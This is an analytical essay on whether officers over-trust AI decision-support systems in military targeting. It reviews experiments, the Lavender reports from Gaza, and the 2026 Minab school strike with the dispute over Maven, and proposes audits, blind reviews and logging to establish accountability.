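In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested how advice affects a decision that has a right answer. In 2024, they had 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy each watch 12 short video clips and control a simulated gun with a mouse. A person appeared near friendly soldiers, carrying a weapon or something harmless such as a camera or phone. The trainees had orders to fire only if they positively identified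 hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those an object-recognition system would produce, and some of those labels were wrong.

Dobos and colleagues found that neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on the trainees' decisions. They suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes, and note that the briefing had warned that labels might be inaccurate.

The trainees' own visual judgment wasn't especially reliable, though. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logit model, trainees viewing the clearer footage in the first series of clips chose correctly about 93 percent of the time when the person carried a rifle but only about 29 percent of the time when the person carried a camera, meaning they usually shot the person with the camera. Correct labels could therefore have improved their decisions considerably, but there was no detectable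 improvement.

For the same clips, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, with a standard error of 0.21. If trainees chose correctly 70 percent of the time on average, the data would be compatible with anything from about 61 to 78 percent when the label was correct. An experiment this small could therefore have missed the effect of a label that prevented one mistake in five. The results are good evidence against very strong deference in this setting, but they can't show that labels have no effect.

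The setting also favoured independent judgement, because the trainees could see the person and the object. An officer reviewing a Lavender score based on months of phone records has no comparable evidence to check it against, so a warning that the system can be wrong is of little use.

### Trust follows agreement

The triage study measured trust in a system, which is a less direct measure of decision quality. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, asked 263 civilians without medical training to choose between casualties in several scenarios. Participants then saw an artificial decision-maker make the same or the opposite choice in a similar scenario, and rated how much they trusted it. One group could open an explanation by pressing a button, another saw it automatically, and a third got none.

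When the artificial decision-maker had made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. Trust was somewhat lower without explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance. Showing an explanation automatically did not produce more trust than hiding it behind a button.

Smith and colleagues found that removing the explanation lowered the odds of a higher rating by about 36 percent among participants who disagreed with the system and by about 10 percent among those who agreed. The difference between the two groups was not significant, so the study doesn't give real support to the idea that explanations had more effect on either group. Smith and colleagues nevertheless write that explanations had the greatest effect when participants already agreed with the system, which is the opposite of the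 pattern in their estimates.

The finding about agreement is more useful for judging military decisions. In scenarios with no agreed right answer, people tended to trust a system that decided as they did. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work as part of a programme on whether people will delegate more readily to an AI that decides as they do. Such an AI might earn a commander's trust while making the same mistakes as the commander. If a commander and an AI each misjudge 10 cases in 100, and the cases are different, their disagreements reveal all 20 errors. But if they misjudge the same 10 cases, they never disagree, and the commander gets no warning.

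### Twenty seconds for a name

The best-known evidence for deference comes from Gaza. The reports of 20-second approvals with Lavender and the claim that commanders accepted an error rate of about 10 percent both come from interviews that the journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024. Others have repeated these figures, including a technology journalist quoted by Common Dreams, but that isn't further evidence for them. The documentary *NAZA*, which Abraham directed with Rachel Szor, adds testimony. It draws on 24 anonymous members of Israel's military and intelligence services and on earlier reporting, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026).

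The Israeli military disputes the film's account. *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* (Shapiro, 2026) reports the military's objection to the witnesses' qualifications. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports that trained air force staff and military lawyers were involved, and that the air force sometimes diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared. Diverting a missile shows that someone was exercising judgement late in the attack, but not whether anyone had properly checked the name on the list.

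An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, describes the written procedure. A trained intelligence analyst must identify each target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. A final approval lasting 20 seconds might be reasonable if the analyst had spent hours on the file. But if the analyst had accepted Lavender's score without checking it, neither person would have judged the target. Testimony that people skipped steps could still be true, because the written procedure shows only what they were supposed to do.

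Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, call the reports that decisions were made within seconds "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* takes the reports of checks lasting under a minute more seriously, and suggests that such short checks resulted from a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and tired analysts.

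The number of strikes alone can't show how long officers spent checking each target, because that also depends on how many officers did the checking. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites the army's statement that it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. Twenty officers each working ten hours a day could have spent nearly half an hour on each target, while two officers would have had less than three minutes.

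Even if confirmed, the 20-second figure would show only how quickly officers decided, not whether they deferred to Lavender. The 10 percent error rate could be more revealing if it were clear whether it applied before or after the officers' review. If 10 percent of Lavender's nominations were wrong, and 10 percent of the names that officers approved were also wrong, the review had not improved accuracy. If the rate had fallen to 3 percent after review, the officers would have caught most of the errors, however quickly they worked.

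Some of Israel's harshest critics also don't blame misplaced trust in a machine. In *'NAZA'*, Abraham and Szor (2026) describe the killing of civilians as calculated and intentional. Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders already intended mass killing and that AI supplied the means. Kahn and colleagues don't share that view of the war, but they also emphasise what commanders chose to accept. An officer who approves every name above a certain score because a superior ordered it isn't showing automation bias. The officer still isn't making an independent judgement, but training in scepticism would do little unless the order changed.

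### Overruling a correct system

The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own incorrect judgement, an error that falls under algorithm aversion in the four-cell table.

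The case fits that cell less well if the poor interface Wood mentions kept the crew from understanding the identification, because people can't weigh advice they haven't understood. Either way, more scepticism about automation would not have helped the crew.

The harm from rejecting correct advice also depends on what the advice was. An officer who wrongly rejects a nominated target usually loses an opportunity to strike, which could be serious if the target is a launcher about to fire, but one who wrongly rejects a warning that an aircraft is civilian may kill everyone on board. The reluctance that Shereshevsky and colleagues found would therefore tend to protect civilians when the system proposes targets, but the same reluctance towards its warnings would endanger them. An evaluation should count the two kinds of advice separately.

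### What a short experiment leaves out

The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian trainees watched 12 clips. Neither experiment could reproduce the tenth hour of a night shift, or a bad recommendation that appears after an officer has approved 300 sound ones. Bad advice was also common in both, so the participants had more reason to stay alert than an officer who rarely sees a mistake would have.

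A study participant also faces no penalty for refusing, while a reviewing officer can be under pressure to approve targets. Ben Daniel recounts a cabinet discussion, first reported by the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, that took place two days into the war. The chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Officers who review targets can feel this kind of pressure through a quota, or just from knowing that their superiors want more approvals.

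Orders can also change what counts as an acceptable strike. In 2014, Israel accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant, according to a former military legal adviser cited in the NZ Herald. The group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, puts the figure in the Gaza war at about 15 for a low-level Hamas member. The Jerusalem Post reports that such figures were never meant to lead to automatic approval. Researchers could test whether they do so anyway by giving half the participants in an experiment a quota or a casualty threshold. Kahn and colleagues similarly suggest team experiments to study orders to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

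Real conditions could also make people more careful. Approving a strike in a survey kills no one, and an officer who expects to answer for a mistake may examine the advice more closely. But a second reader of Schneier's post wonders whether the Israeli participants were more cautious because they knew researchers were watching. The experiments therefore can't establish how much officers defer in war, or even whether the results are more likely to overstate or understate it.

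### Data that could settle the dispute

An armed force could measure deference by planting known errors in its officers' daily work as well as in trials. Airport security similarly inserts images of fictional weapons into screeners' X-ray images. A targeting unit could plant recommendations with a detectable fault, such as an image that contradicts the label. The software would block any planted target from going further, whatever the officer decided. This would be safest in an exercise or on a copy of the live queue, but the length of the shift and the number of recommendations should match real operations.

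If officers accepted 20 of 100 planted errors, their true acceptance rate would probably lie between about 13 and 29 percent. The unit would need about 100 planted errors at the start of a shift and another 100 at the end to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in that rate from 10 to 25 percent. It would also have to record how often officers accepted sound recommendations, since an officer could avoid every planted error by rejecting every recommendation.

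For a second kind of evidence, the force could take a random sample of real recommendations, including those that officers refused, and have other qualified people judge each target from the original evidence without seeing the system's recommendation or the officer's decision. Investigators could then try to establish what each target really was. IEMed (2025) lists a lack of assessments after operations among the concerns about Israel's use of AI targeting. Without such assessments, nobody can compare the error rate before and after human review.

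The system's records should also show when the officer opened the file, which evidence they looked at and whether they formed a view before seeing the recommendation. Together with staffing records and orders, this information would help explain why officers defer to the system. If officers accept more planted errors late in a shift, fatigue is the likely reason, and shorter shifts might help. If they start accepting many more on the day a commander demands more targets, the commander should withdraw the demand or assign more reviewers.

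## What a later review can establish

Records of what officers opened, read and dismissed matter most after a strike has gone wrong, when investigators have to reconstruct the decision. A post-hoc review is an examination of a decision after the event, from a unit's own debrief to a formal investigation. Reviewers have to find out what people knew, what their screens displayed and who decided what, unless they judge the decision only by its results. The American strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, shows how much of this outsiders can find out nine months later.

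### The strike of 28 February 2026

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school during lessons on the first morning of the war. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from the following month, reports that there were three missiles and that between 170 and 264 pupils were present. After the first explosion, the principal reportedly moved children into a prayer room and phoned their parents, and the second missile hit that room. UN investigators later counted two hits on the school and found that the second killed many of the children who had moved to the upper floor, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026).

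Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Iranian officials reported at least 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Yeung's CNN report, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (2026). Independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). Amnesty International (2026) gives 168, including more than 100 children, and the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* gives at least 175. Iranian state media reported the highest figure, 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. Since 168 appears both as the total and as the number of children, somebody may have mistaken one for the other. In March, AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) said its reporters could not reach the site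 to check. Airwars has since published the names and ages of the dead, so others can check its count person by person.

### How a school kept a military label

The school building had once been part of the base. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers were removed, and the school got three public entrances and walls painted blue and pink. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* shows that the school also had a website and a years-long social media presence. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the US military with intelligence on foreign forces, still labelled the building as part of the military installation. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly used that label to produce target coordinates without checking it against current imagery.

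The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst recorded the change in 2019, in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

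The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, so it would date from about 2019. According to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a satellite image from 2018 already showed bright walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both reports are correct, the imagery on file probably showed a school too, and a careful look might have been enough to identify it despite the imagery's age.

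In July, CNN published an account more critical of the people involved, relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". Analysts could not update everything before the strikes began.

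An officer can act on an alert on the screen, but not on a note in an unconnected tool. It would help to know how many targets had the same alert. If only this building and a few others did, whoever dismissed it made a serious mistake. If 900 of 1,000 targets did, the alert gave little information about any one of them, and the fault would lie with whoever decided to attack from a list that was mostly out of date.

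### What the inquiries have found and published

The Pentagon opened an inquiry into the strike under Army Regulation 15-6, in which a commander appoints an officer to establish facts and recommend action. Lawfare reports that the inquiry was led by a general from outside the chain of command of those involved. By 11 March, sources had told Ali and Stewart (2026) of Reuters that outdated targeting data might be to blame. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, investigators interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike and submitted their findings to Central Command in April.

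As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published those findings. President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. On 19 May, according to Shalev, Admiral Cooper of Central Command conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" it with an American missile. An official told CNN that the inquiry was delayed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress asked for the results in July. In September the Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing, although officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months.

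The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran is the only official body that has published a full account. The Human Rights Council created it in 2022 to investigate the repression of protests there. Its report of 17 September covers two American strikes as well as Iran's crackdown on protests in late 2025 and early 2026. The mission interviewed 73 people and used satellite imagery, videos and analysis of munitions. It concluded that the school building "was the intended point of impact" and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The State Department told CNN that the administration did not find the report credible.

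The finding about the point of impact rules out a stray missile aimed at the base. Craters and fragments can establish where a weapon was aimed, but they cannot show whether anyone who chose that point knew the building was a school. The mission needed records or witnesses from the American side to learn that, and Washington did not answer three of its letters. Iran refused it free access to the country and answered about a quarter of its requests.

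The mission therefore had to infer a state of mind from how easily anyone could have found out the truth. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) reports that the mission called the failure of target verification reckless, but thinks it could have said more to make a convincing case. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) calls the mission's legal reasoning unconvincing.

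The doubts come partly from how much a prosecutor would have to prove. Just Security argues that a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court requires intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence would not qualify. It considers dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law, a more realistic charge. The prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty to check the data, knew or should have known of that duty, and failed to perform it. The prosecutor would not have to prove intent to hit a school, but would have to identify the person who failed, and only the Pentagon's records are likely to show who that was.

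A finding about precautions requires less evidence. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* concluded in March that the United States had failed to take all feasible precautions. They could do so because anyone could establish what the building was and how simple a check would have been. Nasu (2025) distinguishes how armed forces apply the law during operations, through training and supervision, from how courts apply it afterwards. An armed force can act within weeks on the finding that a label was out of date, while a court may need years to establish what one officer believed. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law is ill suited to giving the public the quick clarity it wants after an attack.

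### Old data or too much trust in Maven

Air Force Times reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had been used to identify the school as a target. The public still has no direct answer, and published accounts differ on how much the software was to blame.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said that human analysts had probably put the base on a target list years earlier and that the military uses AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. The military's internal inquiry reportedly took a similar view. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* reports that the inquiry described the misidentification as a common but sometimes devastating human error.

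Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was one of several contributing causes, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. The headline on Erfan's summary, that the Pentagon blames AI, goes further than the officials did. Maven helped cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it nevertheless added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags errors that human reviewers have missed.

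Other accounts give Maven a larger part in the campaign. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon relied on it to identify the top-priority targets, and The Decoder writes that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts don't establish that Maven recommended the school. A figure for the whole campaign doesn't show how one building got onto the list, and none of the accounts includes a record of what Maven displayed for that building.

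Separating the claims about Maven resolves much of the dispute. Maven might have picked out the building as a new target, ranked a target that was already in the database, or failed to warn about a bad entry. Staff might also have skipped a check because they thought the software had done it. Old data makes only the first unlikely. A ranking algorithm could place a target with a false label from 2013 near the top of a list, making the label look recently confirmed. Just Security raises this possibility, and Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues more generally that such systems can amplify failures they did not create.

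Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search could have found the school. That may well be true, and it is a good argument for a better tool, but it is not evidence about what the existing tool did in February.

The reports from CNN and Bloomberg also appear to conflict. In one, the platform issued a warning and officials ignored it, while in the other, staff were waiting for a warning that never came. Both could be right if the alerts concerned only the age of the record and staff expected Maven to flag contradictions in its content, or if the alerts appeared in a different program. A copy of the target's page as it looked in late February would resolve the discrepancy.

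On the public evidence, the false label came first, and people created it. Overreliance on Maven is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from anonymous officials describing an unpublished review. The claim that Maven itself recommended the school as a target has the least support.

### Three verdicts on the same evidence

Under the legal test, reviewers consider what information was reasonably available at the time. Little of the evidence about the school relies on hindsight, because the fence, the painted walls and the analyst's note were all years old when the strike happened. The reviewers' verdict still depends on whose information they consider.

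An approving commander probably saw a fixed target on a Revolutionary Guard base, labeled by the responsible agency. Just Security notes that military lawyers also review targets, but a legal review based on the DIA's label could not have exposed the error. If the commander saw nothing else, approving the strike might have been reasonable. Approval would be much harder to defend if the commander knew that the list contained unverified entries and went ahead for speed. The armed forces also have an optional procedure called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Nobody has said publicly whether Central Command used it. Without knowing that and who saw the alerts, an outsider can't judge the commander.

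The targeting staff could have consulted more information. American doctrine requires them to use current data and review intelligence from all sources rather than simply accept a database label. The building was fixed in place, satellites could photograph it freely, and its website was public. Albergotti's sources partly defend the staff. They say that reviewers check targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and that without an older image for comparison they had little reason to doubt this one. That would explain why they missed a new wall, but it hardly explains why they missed a football pitch and playground markings.

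The staff's better defence is lack of time. Suppose each of the first day's 1,000 targets had needed a 30-minute check of recent imagery and public maps. Those checks would have taken 500 hours, which 50 people could work in one ten-hour day but a few overworked officers could not have managed in the last days before the war. The staff as a group therefore seems to have failed the test, but a particular officer may not have, if a superior had set a pace that left no time for checks.

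The institution is most clearly at fault. One of its analysts had recorded the correct fact in 2019, and its auditors had criticised the database a year later. The danger of such errors had been clear since 1999, when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly relying on an outdated map. It is reasonable to expect the Pentagon to find 50 people for a day, particularly for a list it had compiled over decades. Instead it had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, according to Bloomberg, and none of them reviewed the Minab site. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

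The verdict on the institution depends least on secret records. Outsiders can use old satellite images, audit reports and a school's website to establish what the organisation could have known, but to judge the commander they would need to see what the system displayed on screen.

### A strike whose reviewers left out the software

In October 2019, US forces raided a compound near Barisha, in north-western Syria, where they had found Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. During the raid, US aircraft fired on a van. NPR reported that two men died and that a third, who was badly wounded but survived, said they were civilians. The military rejected his claim. Maven's role in the strike became public only in 2026.

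Between those dates, nobody outside the military could ask what Maven had contributed. A survivor can describe where the van was going and what it carried, but neither he nor the journalists and lawyers who take up his case can dispute a label on a screen if they don't know the software was used. The public debate about the strike therefore left out one possible cause for more than six years. The disclosure does not show that the software caused anyone to fire, since the crew may have relied entirely on what they could see.

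A simple remedy would be for every assessment of civilian harm to state whether an AI-DSS contributed to the strike, which version it was and what it displayed. This would also help with studies like the one of Somalia, where outsiders can't tell which strikes used AI. In a campaign like the one against Iran, where Maven supported almost every strike, recording that AI was used would add very little, and the description of what the system displayed would be the important part.

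### Reviewers who know how the story ended

Even with complete records, a reviewer who knows the outcome will tend to judge a decision differently from one who doesn't. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975, in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*. Students read a short account of a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, then estimated how likely each of four endings had been. Students who were not told the ending put the chance of a British victory at about 34 percent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57 percent. The estimate for a Gurkha victory was about 21 percent among students not told the ending and about 38 percent among those told that the Gurkhas had won. In further experiments, the effect persisted even when Fischhoff asked participants to answer as if they did not know the ending.

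Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested for outcome bias in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a surgeon operates on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients die from it. Participants rated the decision nearly a point higher on a seven-point scale when the man lived than when he died, although they knew everything relevant that the surgeon had known. Outcomes influenced the ratings even of participants who, when asked, said they should not.

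*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, is probably the most relevant study for military reviews because it concerned precautions. Some participants were asked whether a city should pay for flood protection, and 24 percent thought it should. Others were given the same evidence but told that a flood had happened, and 57 percent found the city negligent for not having paid. Warning a third group about hindsight made no significant difference.

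Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgments. In 1991, Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

None of these participants were military investigators, who may instead be lenient because they have colleagues to protect. But the experiments still give good reason to distrust a panel judging whether staff at Central Command should have checked the Minab entry, because its members all know about the children.

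The obvious remedy is to hide the outcome from the reviewer. One officer assembles the file as it stood before the strike, and another, who doesn't know what happened, judges the decision. Any officer would recognise the Minab case, so an investigator could disguise it by changing the place names and putting it among 50 other target files, then give the set to 50 qualified officers under the time limits that applied in February. If 40 of them sent the disguised file back for newer imagery, the original staff fell below an ordinary standard of care. If only five did, the error was hard to see in the time allowed, and the time limit was more to blame.

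Hiding the outcome from reviewers also leaves some problems unsolved. Whoever assembles the file knows the outcome and may include too many clues or too few. Officers in a test may examine the file more carefully than they would at work. A blind panel can establish only whether the decision was sound given the file, so if the file was wrong, others still have to investigate why.

### The decisions nobody reviews

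Investigators mostly examine strikes that went badly, which are not a fair sample. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes, 800 after a careful decision and 200 after a careless one. Of these, 2 percent of the careful strikes and 6 percent of the careless ones harm civilians.

| | Civilians harmed | No harm recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful decision | 16 | 784 | 800 |
| Careless decision | 12 | 188 | 200 |
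| All strikes | 28 | 972 | 1,000 |

If the force reviews only the 28 harmful strikes, it finds that 12 of the decisions, or 43 percent, were careless. The share across all decisions is 20 percent. The force also misses 188 of its 200 careless decisions, and the officers who made them keep believing their method works.

The remedy is to review a random sample of strikes in which nothing went wrong, and of proposals that officers refused. A sample of 100 uneventful strikes would contain about 19 careless decisions. These cases involve no disaster that could bias reviewers, but a good outcome can make them too lenient, so the outcome should be hidden here as well.

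Random review is very good at finding common habits but usually misses rare errors. If one target in 1,000 is a school labeled as a military site, a sample of 100 has only about a 10 percent chance of including it. But if staff dismissed alerts about old data for half of all targets, the chance that ten randomly chosen files would include no such dismissal is about one in 1,000. If CNN's sources are right that officials repeatedly ignored these warnings, an afternoon reviewing ten random files before the war could have exposed the practice.

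If each review takes two working days, 100 of them would still occupy one person for most of a year. Strikes with "no harm recorded" may also have harmed people whom nobody looked for, so some cases in the middle column may belong in the column to its left. Those errors would invalidate any comparison of the grades with the decisions' results, though the blind grading itself would still be valid.

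### Logs, and what a replay can reproduce

A review can establish what an officer saw only if it was recorded. A useful log would contain the inputs, model version and screen contents that engineers need to rerun a case, along with every alert and the name of whoever dismissed it. In the Minab dispute, nine months of anonymous briefings have failed to establish a fact that a single stored page and its list of clicks could show.

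If no one saved what the screen showed, engineers may try to recreate it by running the case again. But the database may have changed since, as the entry for the school presumably has. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model, or the armed force may have replaced it, as the Pentagon did with Claude. If an investigator opened the Minab file in the current Maven, even with the old data restored, the new function from Palantir's update might flag the building. The staff in February would then look careless for missing a warning that did not exist at the time.

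Language models also make review harder because many of them generate words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. Even without that randomness, small differences in the order of the hardware's calculations can occasionally change an answer, so a single replay proves little. Suppose the stored log shows that the system gave no warning, but engineers run the identical case 100 times and get a warning in 60. The officer was unlucky not to get a warning, but the system fails to give one in about 40 percent of runs, a serious fault that the log alone could not have revealed. If nobody stored the original output, though, the 60 warnings can't show whether the officer received one.

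Replays are most useful for testing what would have changed the result. An engineer could restore the February version, add the analyst's 2019 note and see whether the site drops off the list. If it does, connecting the two databases would probably have prevented the strike. If the site stays near the top, the software gives too little weight to corrections, and connecting the databases would not have been enough.

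A log cannot record attention. It can show that an alert was on the screen for four seconds before an officer closed it, but not whether the officer read it. It will also leave out a superior's spoken instruction to keep moving. Interviews can fill some of these gaps if they take place within days, before people have heard everyone else's account. Once staff know that the log will count against them, some will click through every required page without reading it, which would make their work look more careful than it was.

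### Secrecy and self-investigation

Armed forces have good reasons for keeping some of these records secret. A full account of the Minab target file could reveal what American satellites can see and how the military chooses its targets. But little of that information is needed to answer the most important questions about the decision. The Pentagon could publish the age of the image, whether an alert appeared, how many people looked at the entry and how long they spent on it, without revealing much that an enemy could use. Investigators from outside the armed forces who hold security clearances could check the rest, though the public would still have to trust their account of what was left out.

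Independence is harder to arrange. A general from outside the chain of command of the people involved led the Minab inquiry, which is better than letting a unit investigate itself. But the general still belonged to the same armed forces, and the findings went to Central Command, whose officers had prepared the target. Some of the failures also lay with the agency that kept the database and the political leaders who cut the civilian-harm staff, and a general appointed to investigate one strike has little power to judge a defence secretary's budget decisions.

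Calling a strike a "mistake" can also end an inquiry too early. Lawfare notes that the United States called its August 2021 strike in Afghanistan, which killed ten civilians, a "tragic mistake", and predicts a similar phrase for Minab. Such a finding may be true of the last officer in the chain but leave the database, the staffing and the pace of work unchanged.

An outside inquiry avoids the conflict of interest but may not get the evidence. The UN mission was independent of the Pentagon but could not see the records available to the Pentagon's own investigators. A standing body of outsiders with the legal power to demand logs would have both independence and access to records, as accident investigators do in civil aviation. Congress could create one for the United States, but it would need to be in place before a strike, because logs may be lost if nobody has ordered the force to keep them.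 The body could not compel a foreign government to let it visit the site or count the dead, and a government at war might ignore its findings.
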